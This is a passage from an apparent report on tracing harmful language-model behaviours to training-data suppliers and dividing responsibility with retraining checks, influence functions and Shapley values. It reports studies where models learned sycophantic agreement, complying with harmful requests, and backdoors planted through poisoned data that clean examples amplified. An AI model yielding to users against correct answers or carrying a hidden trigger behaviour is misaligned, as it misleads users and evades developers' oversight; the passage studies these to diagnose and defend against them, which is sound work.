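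An investigator who had stopped at the ranking might have blamed the people who wrote villain stories. The experiment shows that the ranking alone is not evidence against them, but it doesn't fully rule out that their stories contributed, since a story may affect a model differently in pretraining than in later fine-tuning.

A fair retraining check uses the same starting model and settings, and includes a control in which the investigator removes an equal amount of randomly chosen data. Without the control, a fall in the harm score might be due only to the smaller dataset. The investigator should also test general ability, because a model that has learned less overall may also show less of the harmful behaviour.

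How the investigator alters the data also matters. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of a model's fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects on four models, but rewriting their answers had strong effects. In one test on Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the researchers selected the examples that seemed most helpful in teaching the model to refuse harmful requests.

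| Change to the selected examples | Safety score on the HarmBench test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Delete them | 0.83 |
| Rewrite their answers to discourage refusal | 0.42 |
| Rewrite the same number of random examples instead | 0.63 |

The influence functions had therefore found examples with unusual leverage, even though deleting them changed almost nothing. But this leverage doesn't establish that the original examples caused the harmful behaviour. The rewritten answers show only what those examples could have taught the model, which is no reason to blame whoever wrote the originals.

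The investigator should delete the source if the baseline is a model trained without it, or replace its bad answers with acceptable ones if the baseline is a model trained on acceptable data. If the harmful behaviour persists after either change, this does not prove the source harmless, since another source may be able to cause the same harm without it.

### Olmo 2: a behaviour traced to its data

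*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) is the most complete investigation of a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. It comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire's researchers could do the work because the Allen Institute had released Olmo 2's training data and copies of the model from before and after preference tuning.

Before preference tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. Afterwards it often complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, though it still refused most harmful requests without one. For example, when given the prompt "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor ...", the model complied in 0 of 100 attempts before tuning and 95 of 100 after. Without the word limit, it refused every time, both before and after tuning.

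To build a probe, the researchers had another AI model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that showed this pattern most clearly. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's answer from those for the later model's answer, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the earlier model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests only when a formatting instruction was present, so the probe seemed to capture the right behaviour.

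They then scored all 378,000 preference pairs in the training data. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred answer and measured how closely the difference pointed in the probe's direction. The highest-scoring pairs contained requests for crude or sexual stories about real people and cartoon characters, often with detailed instructions about style. In each, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

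The researchers altered the data in three ways, repeated the preference tuning and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Drop every pair with an answer from four of the 20 AI models that wrote the data | 84% |

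Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, while the other two changes did not noticeably affect it. Removing pairs or swapping their labels made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Once the probe was built, using it to rank the data cost about $30 in computing time. A gradient-based method related to influence functions cost about $320, and an AI judge cost $500. The probe also gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

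These results identify the harmful data much more clearly than they identify a responsible contributor. The Allen Institute had several of the 20 models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. The success of swapping labels suggests much of the harm came from the grading. GPT-4o was in effect the annotator, following the Allen Institute's instructions, so the models that wrote the answers may deserve less of the blame than the 84% figure suggests.

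That figure is also hard to compare with the other two. If the data drew on all 20 models equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. Goodfire used four ranking methods to pick the worst four models, and each method picked a different set, so the company behind one of the 20 models could reasonably object to being blamed based on a single ranking.

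### Olmo 3: behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried something similar on Olmo 3 and mostly failed. They fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model on only 25,000 examples, about 1% of the supervised fine-tuning data. They then looked for the sources of seven behaviours: refusing harmful requests, using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring China's government and telling users that their feelings are valid.

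The researchers ranked the examples for each behaviour with a probe, an AI judge, changes in activations and EK-FAC, a common approximation to influence functions. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one trained without the same number of random examples. For most behaviours, the targeted removals did no better than the random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. The researchers also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold type as often as before.

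Removing the examples that the probe had linked to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the training had failed. The resulting model behaved like one with no fine-tuning in every other respect too.

Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest made the model refuse less. Training on coding problems alone did not teach it to refuse, but adding the top-ranked refusal examples did. This is strong evidence because the same examples passed both a removal test and an addition test.

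Most of the methods worked when the researchers knew where the bad data was, so bad methods alone don't explain the failures. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
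|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Removal using the true labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Some bad examples evidently had more effect than others, so counting a vendor's bad examples is a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

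Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours they could not remove. One is that fine-tuning teaches them through a faint signal spread across all the data. The other is that the model had already learned them in midtraining as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean, and this result fits either explanation.

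They favour the second explanation for Olmo 3, whose midtraining data already included conversations of the kind later used for fine-tuning. When they made the midtrained model begin its answers with "Okay", as its reasoning often did anyway, it showed more of the behaviours without any fine-tuning. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a model that had not been through midtraining. The second explanation is therefore plausible for most of the behaviours. The exception is telling users that their feelings are valid, which fine-tuning did seem to teach and filtering still could not remove.

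The study is limited by its small sample and low-compute training, and its model gave usable answers much less often than the published Olmo 3. The researchers also told the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for signs of deference, an odd way to find sentences about valid feelings. But the same instructions worked on the financial advice, and the researchers deleted the bold markers without relying on any ranking.

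### When no contributor stands out

A similar failure occurred with sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports that the rate at which Olmo 3 did this on factual questions rose from 12% to 32% during preference tuning. The researchers used Goodfire's probe method to remove as many as 60,000 pairs, but the rate did not fall. Only 11 examples in the data involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

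The cause was how the developer had paired the answers. In much of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answers and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Preference tuning teaches a model the difference between the two sets of answers, and sycophancy was part of that difference even where no single answer showed it. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%.

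Blank and colleagues trained 15 further models on answers from other pairs of models. The log ratio of each pair's sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the results. Training models only to imitate the preferred answers, without contrasts, produced less than half of the increase.

Responsibility in this case lies with the developer's choice to pair the two Qwen models, not with any pair of answers or either model alone. An investigator would miss this by only ranking examples, or by listing the two models as sources and leaving out the developer. As with filtering, the remedy is to count the pairing as part of the developer's method. Letting a judge choose between answers from many models would be a reasonable reference method, and it produced less sycophancy.

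Other behaviours may have no identifiable contributor. If coding problems alone and science problems alone both bring out a liberal lean, neither group of contributors did anything in particular to cause it. The Shapley value would still divide the whole increase among them because of its efficiency axiom. If ten sources could each produce the full effect alone, each would get a tenth. These shares would look like findings about the ten contributors, although the effect reflects the model's earlier training.

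An investigator should not report individual shares of responsibility for a harmful behaviour if removing the suspected sources reduces it no more than removing random data does. The investigator should instead look at earlier training stages and the developer's choices. If those don't explain the behaviour either, nobody can assign the harm to particular contributors, though a victim may still have a claim against the developer.

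### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so an investigator has to trace a behaviour to the model's past attempts and the scores they received. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient-based methods can do this. Nautiyal trained a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He introduced the link with a few examples, then strengthened it by giving bonus scores to some attempts early in reinforcement learning, so he knew which attempts were responsible.

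The methods found the responsible attempts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Steps in which every attempt received the same score produced no update, so the methods were mostly separating steps that changed the model from steps that did not. Among the steps that did change it, none of the methods could pick out the responsible attempts.

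Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each attempt, using fresh attempts from a saved copy of the model. A method's score was its chance of ranking an attempt with the behaviour above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. After allowing for how fluent the attempts were, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs with identical settings. With a new batch of attempts from the second run's model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. An investigator could therefore blame or clear a vendor depending on which batch they drew.

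Retraining gave much clearer results. In an earlier, closely matched set of three runs, removing the responsible attempts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other attempts had no effect in any run. Nautiyal recommends repeating every attribution over several runs and batches, and checking that it beats simple rankings by gradient size and fluency. His model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the behaviour was a single planted word, so results may differ for larger models and subtler behaviours.

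The difficulty of identifying individual attempts may not matter much for allocating responsibility, because no outside contributor wrote them. The relevant people are those who chose the tasks and decided what to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with the two words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

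The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing models' answers as training data, so a rewarded habit can return in the next round of fine-tuning. OpenAI did not publish a controlled retraining check, but its explanation is convincing because the habit was concentrated in one personality and that personality's reward favoured it. Searching only GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would have identified an earlier model as the contributor, although the habit began with a reward that OpenAI designed.

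## Choosing a rule when causes overlap or combine

Once retraining checks have tied a harmful behaviour to several sources, the investigator needs a rule for dividing responsibility among them. If each source had the same effect whatever else the developer trained on, leave-one-out and the Shapley value would give the same shares. They give different shares when sources duplicate, complete or counteract one another.

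### Three ways to reach 30 points

In each of three invented cases, source A is a vendor's set of bad medical answers, and A and one other source together raise a model's harm score by 30 points.

- Duplicates: source B is another vendor's set of similar bad answers, and either set alone would cause the full 30 points.
- Combination: source C contains only sound answers and does no harm alone. A alone causes 2 points, but training on both causes 30.
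- Mitigation: A alone would cause 40 points, and source D, a set of safety examples, lowers this to 30.

| | Harm from each alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates (A, B) | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 15, 15 |
| Combination (A, C) | 2, 0 | 30, 28 | 16, 14 |
| Mitigation (A, D) | 40, 0 | 30, −10 | 35, −5 |

The leave-one-out figures again add up to too little for the duplicates and too much for the combination. They total zero for the duplicates, because either set does all the damage without the other, and 58 points for the combination. The Shapley values total 30 points every time, but they include 14 points for a supplier whose answers were all sound.

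With two sources, the Shapley value is a source's effect alone plus half of the interaction between them. For A and B,

φ_A = v(A) + ½ [ v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) ]

The expression in brackets is the interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. It is −30 for the duplicates, 28 for the combination and −10 for the mitigation. An investigator can measure it by training four models: one with neither source, two with one source each and one with both. With more than two sources, three or more can also interact. The Shapley value divides each of these interactions equally among the sources involved.

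Many attribution methods leave out interactions between sources. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving each source a fixed score cannot represent sources that duplicate or complete one another. Influence functions have this fault when investigators add up the scores of individual examples. If a dataset contains many near-copies of a harmful example, removing any one of them changes little, so the sum greatly underestimates the effect of removing them all.

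Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples a and b:

κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b

Here u_a and u_b are the estimated changes that each example makes to the model's parameters, and H_f describes how the measured behaviour curves as the parameters change. When that curvature is positive, κ is positive if the two examples affect the behaviour in similar ways and negative if in opposite ways. In tests on six combinations of dataset and small model, the corrected estimates matched retraining results much better than simple sums did. The correction covers only pairs, so it can still miss a harm that occurs only when three sources combine.

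### Duplicates in real training data

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. When asked about a wide range of other subjects, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The researchers altered the data in various ways and trained 12 models on each version, varying the random starting point and the order of the examples.

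| Change to the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Remove a random 20% | about 45% |
| Remove the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Remove the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

A random 5% of the examples reproduced the full effect, but 1% did not. Suppose 20 vendors had each supplied a random 5%. Leave-one-out would assign no responsibility to any of them, because the model would have turned out the same without any one vendor's data. The Shapley value would assign each vendor about a twentieth of the responsibility for the harm. Leave-one-out can also miss a single contributor who spreads poisoned data over several accounts, because removing any one account may not change the result.

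Real vendors' examples would not be a random sample, and Rosser and Lee also found that some bad examples do far more harm than others. Training on one selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another gave 20%.

Reading the examples would not reliably show which were worse. WildGuard, a model that detects harmful text, classified all the advice as unsafe, but removing the 20% it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. The most influential advice tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong. One example told somebody returning to work to explain the gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A suggestion that an engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course was among the least influential. Paulo and colleagues found no property of the text that fully explained the difference in influence.

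The most influential examples also differed between models. Repeating the calculation with different random seeds for the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Removing another model's most influential examples also affected Olmo 3 less than removing its own. A vendor who sold the same file to two developers could therefore have a large causal share in one case and a small one in the other, despite behaving identically in both.

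### How the law tests overlapping causes

Courts faced the problem of duplicates long before machine learning. In a standard example, two campers each negligently leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Neither camper meets this test, because the other's fire would have destroyed the lodge anyway.

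Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, model overdetermined cases as cooperative games. They show that the "but for" test considers only what a person adds to the whole group, as leave-one-out does for training data. The test ignores what the person would have added to smaller groups, where each camper's fire makes a difference.

A second test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, is whether an act was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). An act passes if some set of the acts that took place was enough to cause the harm but would not have been enough without that act. Each fire passes because it forms a sufficient set by itself.

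Ferey and Dehez discuss several patterns of overlapping causes. They calculate the Shapley shares for the car and lake examples below, and the same formula gives the shares for the other two.

| Case | Passes "but for" | Passes NESS | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires, either of them enough | nobody | both | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Three people lean on a parked car, and any two can push it off a mountain | nobody | all | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
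| Three firms put 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a lake, and more than 75 kills the fish | the first firm | all | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Three people put weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on a bridge, and 6 makes it collapse under a train | nobody | all | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The NESS test identifies the right people in all four cases, but it gives only a yes or no. It treats the firm with 50 units like the firms with 30, although removing the first firm would have saved the fish and removing either one of the others would not. The Shapley value measures how responsible each party is. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the two, using a version of the NESS test to decide who is responsible and the Shapley value to decide how much.

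The NESS test applies to events that either happened or didn't, so using it on a harm score requires a threshold. If the harm is a rise of at least 20 points, A and B both pass in the duplicates case, A and C both pass in the combination case, and only A passes in the mitigation case. A different threshold can change the result. With a threshold of 1 point, A is enough without C in the combination case, and C is no longer a cause.

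The lake and the bridge have identical Shapley shares because the Shapley value gives equal weight to joining first and joining last. At the lake, the first firm could have prevented the harm by holding back but could not have caused it alone. At the bridge, the person with the heaviest weight could have caused the collapse alone, but the bridge would still have collapsed without them. An investigator who thinks that the power to prevent a harm matters more should also report the leave-one-out figures.

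### Whether causation comes in degrees

Ferey and Dehez took the idea of measuring causes with game theory from *Degrees of Causation*, by the philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009). Braham and van Hees start from the NESS test, which classifies an act as either a cause or not a cause. They then count the sufficient sets in which each act is necessary. An act that is necessary in more sets has made a larger causal contribution.

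The count depends on which sufficient sets qualify. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a committee adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four members do, and all five vote for it. The common version of the NESS test counts only sufficient sets in which every act is necessary. Member 1 then appears in one set and each of the others in three, so member 1 gets the smallest share. Braham and van Hees consider this unreasonable because member 1's vote is enough by itself, whereas it takes three of the others to get the proposal adopted without it. They instead count every sufficient set in which a member's act is necessary, even if other acts in the set are not.

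| Method | Member 1 | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Count only sets in which every act is necessary | 8% | 23% |
| Count every set in which this member's act is necessary | 48% | 13% |
| Shapley value | 60% | 10% |

The second method is closely related to the Banzhaf index, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. Braham and van Hees prefer it to the Shapley value because they doubt the linearity axiom. They argue that combining two situations can create a new pattern of causes, so a person's causal contribution to the combination may not equal the sum of their contributions to each part.

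Ferey and Dehez defend the linearity axiom with an example in which polluters A and B damage one fish farm, and B and C damage another. Under the axiom, each polluter's total bill is the same whether a court settles the claims together or separately. A rescaled index does not guarantee this. Linearity is reasonable for the rate of harmful answers because that rate is an average over many questions, which makes it more like the fish farm example than a single vote. Braham and van Hees's doubts are stronger when the harm is one event, such as a patient's death.

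Another measure, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, depends on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a person's act. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that a version of this measure can overlook how many responsible groups a person belongs to. In its example, players 1 and 3 form one responsible pair and players 2 and 3 form another. All three players get a degree of one half, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. A measure based on the Shapley value takes both pairs into account.

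Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reject the whole project of measuring degrees of causation. They list at least seven ways to define these degrees, including how necessary a cause was, how close it came to being sufficient and how much energy it transferred. The definitions often conflict, and the philosophers see no reason to call any one of them the true degree. In their own paper, for example, one author might have had the idea, another put in the most hours and a third written the most words. They recommend dividing responsibility directly by whatever matters in the case, such as the amount of damage each person did or how negligent each was.

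Shapley shares are useful as an agreed way of dividing a total, but they don't reveal the true division of a joint effect. If two sources cause separate amounts of harm, their interaction is zero and a theory of degrees of causation is unnecessary. If the harm is inseparable, dividing it by negligence works when only one party was careless. Two equally negligent vendors of duplicate data would still need a rule, and an equal split is hard to improve on.

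### Clean data that completes a harm

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found the combination case in several experiments in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained models on poisoned examples designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain cue. In some cases the poisoned examples had little effect until the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

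In one experiment, a small image classifier trained on the poisoned data made the planted error on 9.8% of test images containing the cue. After the researchers added correctly labelled images of the same kind, it made the error on 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other kinds lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the amount of added data did not explain the increase.

They found a smaller effect in a language model. When the cue was present, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 6.7% after training only on bad examples. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples replaced most of the bad ones. Without the cue, the rate stayed close to its original level.

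The proposed explanation is that clean data provides a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the cue always appears with the same kind of task, so the model does not learn to separate the two and mostly links the bad behaviour to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the cue or the behaviour, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the cue instead. Clarke and colleagues call this a simplified hypothesis, partly because it does not explain why enough poison sometimes works without any clean data. They tested only small models, on data they had built for the purpose.

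If a classifier trained only on the clean images would almost never make the planted error, the Shapley value assigns about 35 of the 60.5 points to the poison and 25 to the clean images. Testing either set alone would have revealed little or nothing. Usually only the developer can test the mixture, so the developer may be at fault for not testing it.

### What to make of the innocent contributor's share

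The Shapley value gives C's supplier 14 points and A's supplier 16, even though one sold sound medical answers and the other sold bad ones. Such similar shares look like a decisive objection to the method.

C's share is defensible as a statement about causation, because removing C from the training data would lower the harm by 28 points, almost as much as removing A. A developer who needs a quick repair should know this, and a rule that gave C no share would hide it. The share is wrong only if it is used to bill or reprimand C.

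Existing theories distinguish blame from responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a person's degree of blame as roughly the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they believed. C's supplier was fully responsible for the harm reaching 20 points, since it would not have reached that level without C. But if the supplier thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a developer would combine the answers with something like A, its degree of blame is only 0.001.

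Braham and van Hees also warn against inferring responsibility from causal shares alone. They imagine a junior officer who orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, stands by in silence. Their method gives the two officers equal causal shares, but they hold the senior officer more responsible because that officer had the authority to stop the execution.

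The choice of baseline explains much of C's share. Ferey and Dehez include only wrongdoers in their calculation and define v(S) as the harm that would have occurred if everyone outside S had behaved properly. C's supplier behaved properly, so C's answers stay in the training data in every comparison. The harm is 30 points with A's actual answers and zero with acceptable answers in their place, so A gets all 30 points. C gets 14 points only if the investigator asks what would have happened without C's data.

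If the parties to a payment dispute cannot agree on what data would have been acceptable, the investigator can keep C in the calculation and weight the shares by fault afterwards.

C's share also depends on how easily other data could have replaced C's. For example, several suppliers might each provide sound answers, any one set of which would be enough to complete the harm.

| Suppliers of sound answers | A's share | Share of each supplier of sound answers |
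|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 27.5 | 0.25 |

Suppliers of commonplace data therefore get very small shares, which fits the intuition that ordinary data is part of the background. But the shares again depend on how suppliers are grouped. Treating ten suppliers as a single source brings their total back up from about 2.5 points to 14.

The combination case rules out turning Shapley values directly into payments, especially when sources are harmless alone, though it does not refute the Shapley value as a measure of causal share. Even if neither A's supplier nor C's had done anything wrong, the calculation would divide 30 points between them. The developer's decision to combine their data would then be a better place to look for fault.

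### Harm that another source reduces

In the mitigation case, the total harm is 30 points, and the Shapley value assigns 35 to A and −5 to D. A's share is the average of the 40 points it would cause alone and the 30 it adds when D is already present. D's share is the average of the 10-point reduction it makes when added after A and the zero change it makes when added first, since there is then no harm to reduce.

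Neither figure suits a claim for compensation. The patients suffered 30 points of harm, and A's supplier should not owe more because D's safety examples helped. Since D's supplier did nothing wrong, the investigator can treat D as part of the background, which makes A responsible for all 30 points. The 40 points are still relevant to a developer deciding whether to buy from A's supplier again. The 10 points of harm that D prevented are a better measure of D's value than the credit of 5.

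Theories of causation offer little help with mitigation. Braham and van Hees exclude preventive acts, such as a firm putting an antidote into a river along with a toxin, from part of their analysis. Ferey and Dehez describe a case in which two wrongdoers' acts partly cancel out. A car falls into a ravine if the net force on it is at least 10 units in either direction. B pushes with a force of 20, C pushes the opposite way with 15, and A adds 5 in B's direction, which brings the net force to 10. Only A passes the "but for" test, yet the Shapley value is one third for each.

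A source can also seem to reduce harm without containing anything safe. When Paulo and colleagues removed the least influential 20% of the bad career advice, the misalignment rate rose by almost 10 points. Leave-one-out would therefore credit the vendor of that 20% with a reduction of about 10 points, as if the examples were safety data. But they were bad advice, and training on the least influential examples alone still produced a misaligned model. They seem to have reduced the harm mainly by taking the place of worse examples.

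Suppose this vendor's examples alone would have caused 25 points of harm. If we ignore the few misaligned answers the model gave before fine-tuning, the vendor's Shapley value is the average of 25 and −10, or 7.5 points. The vendor would be rewarded under leave-one-out but held partly responsible under the Shapley value. Before crediting any contributor with making a model safer, an investigator should train a model on that contributor's data alone.

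## Computing the shares and what it costs

With three or four sources, an investigator can train a model on every possible set of them and apply the Shapley formula directly. With 20 sources there are 2²⁰ sets, or 1,048,576, including the empty set, which gives the baseline. If each training run took an hour, one machine would need about 120 years. Practical methods either train on a sample of the sets or estimate the scores without training on them.

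### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random sample of them. The investigator takes these steps:

1. Draw a random order of the sources and start from the baseline's harm score.
2. Add the first source, train a model and record the change in the score as that source's marginal contribution.
3. Add the next source, train again from the same starting model and record the further change. Continue until every source is in.
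4. Repeat with new random orders, then average the contributions recorded for each source.

The changes within each order add up to the whole increase in harm, so the estimated shares do too, however few orders the investigator draws. Drawing more orders makes each share more accurate.

The number of orders needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random samples can stray from its true value. Let m be the number of orders and r the width of the range in which marginal contributions can fall. The chance that one source's average is off by more than e is at most 2 exp(−2me²/r²). With n sources, the chance that at least one average is off by more than e is at most n times as large. If the investigator accepts a probability d of such a failure, solving for m gives

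m ≥ (r² / 2e²) ln(2n/d)

If the harm score runs from 0 to 1 and sources can only raise it, r = 1. For 20 sources, an error of at most 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 1,337 orders. Each order takes 20 training runs, for a total of about 26,700. Many of these runs are duplicates, because every order ends with the same full set and there are only 20 possible first sources. An investigator who stores and reuses the scores would need about 19,000 runs. If sources can also lower the score, r = 2 and the number of orders rises fourfold, to 5,348.

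If 20 sources share 30 points of harm, the average share is 1.5 points, so an error of 0.05, or 5 points, could hide it completely. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 33,423 orders, or about 668,000 training runs before accounting for reuse, which is not far below the number needed for the exact calculation.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case number of orders, so fewer may be enough. The number depends only on the ratio of r to e, so if no source ever moves the score by more than 5 points in either direction, 335 orders are enough for an error of 1 point. Investigators rarely know this limit in advance, but after the first hundred orders they can estimate the error from how much each source's contributions vary. A hundred orders of 20 sources still require about 2,000 training runs, which is feasible for short fine-tuning runs on a small model but not for pretraining.

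Permutation sampling also gets little out of each trained model. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, point out that each score helps to estimate at most two shares, those of the source just added and the source added next. An alternative, group testing, trains models on random sets of sources and uses each score to compare every source in the set with every source outside it. These comparisons estimate the differences between shares, which, together with the known total, give the shares. In theory, the number of trainings grows roughly in proportion to n instead of n².

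Wang and Jia report that several studies have found no clear advantage in practice for group testing over permutation sampling. In group testing, a set's score does not help to compare two sources that are both in the set or both outside it. With 20 sources, this is true of about 72% of the sets for any given pair. Permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, so its estimates are less noisy when there are few sources. Most investigations of vendors involve few sources, so permutation sampling, which is also simpler, is the better default.

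### Stopping an order early

Ghorbani and Zou truncate each order. When the score of the current set comes close enough to the score of the full dataset, they stop training and record zero for every remaining source. They decide what is close enough by repeatedly resampling the test questions and measuring how much the score varies by chance. Truncation suits model accuracy, which usually levels off as data accumulates.

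A harm score may not level off. Truncation works well for duplicates, since the second set of bad answers adds nothing to the score. It saves no computation when two sources cause harm only in combination, because the score stays low until both are present.

Truncation can misstate shares when the effects of later sources cancel out. Suppose one vendor's examples raise the harm score by 30 points, a second vendor's raise it by 20, and the developer's safety examples lower it by 20. If these effects add up, the final increase is 30 points. Whenever the first vendor comes first in the order, the score is already at its final level, so truncation records zero for the other two. This happens in a third of the orders, and the second vendor's share falls from 20 points to 13.3. An investigator should therefore run some orders to the end and check that the score stays level after the point where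 truncation would stop.

Ghorbani and Zou also tried going through the training data only once, in a random order, and recording how the score changed after each example. Each order then takes one training run instead of one per example. This shortcut found mislabelled data about as well as the slower method. However, it doesn't compare fully trained models, and an example's contribution depends on what the model has already learned by then.

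### Grouping examples and using smaller models

Calculating shares for sources instead of individual examples saves far more computation than truncation does. Ghorbani and Zou used records from 3,180 patients to predict colon cancer. With the same tolerances as before, the formula gives about 7.5 million training runs for the individual patients but about 29,800 for the 22 health centres that supplied the records. The shares for the centres don't measure any particular patient's contribution.

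If tracing has narrowed 20 vendors to four suspects, the investigator can group the sources further by treating the other 16 vendors as one, then train a model on each of the 32 subsets of the resulting five sources. Merging sources can change the suspects' shares, so the investigator should try at least one other grouping before relying on the result.

Another way to reduce computation is to replace the real model with one that takes less compute to train. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of text for language models with a logistic regression whose only input is which words a text contains. It uses 64 random orders and stores the score of each set to avoid training on the same set twice. With 64 orders of 20 sources and r equal to 1, the formula above guarantees only that the errors stay below about 0.23, although the typical error may be much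 smaller.

The larger risk is that the proxy model learns different things from the same data than the target model does. Xu and colleagues warn that the ranking of sources may not carry over to the target model. Their estimates agreed strongly with the data's usefulness, but they measured usefulness on the same kind of proxy model, so this doesn't test whether the ranking carries over.

A proxy model used to allocate blame must at least be capable of the harmful behaviour. A logistic regression cannot generate dosage advice for a patient, so a smaller language model from the same family is more suitable. Its results still may not apply to the full-sized model, since Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential bad advice differed considerably between language models. The investigator can test the smaller model by training the full-sized one on a few of the same training sets and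 comparing the harm scores.

### Shares from a single training run

Retraining is too expensive for pretraining, where even one extra run may be unaffordable. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* describes a method, In-Run Data Shapley, that calculates shares while the original model trains. It treats each training step as a small game of its own. At step t, the model updates its parameters θₜ using a batch of examples. The payoff of a set S of those examples is

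uₜ(S) = L(q, θₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇L(z, θₜ)) − L(q, θₜ)

where the sum runs over the examples z in S. L is the loss, q is a test example and ηₜ is the learning rate. The payoff is how much the loss on q would have changed at this step if the update had used only the examples in S. By the linearity axiom, an example's share for the whole run is the sum of its shares at each step, and a source's share is the sum over its examples.

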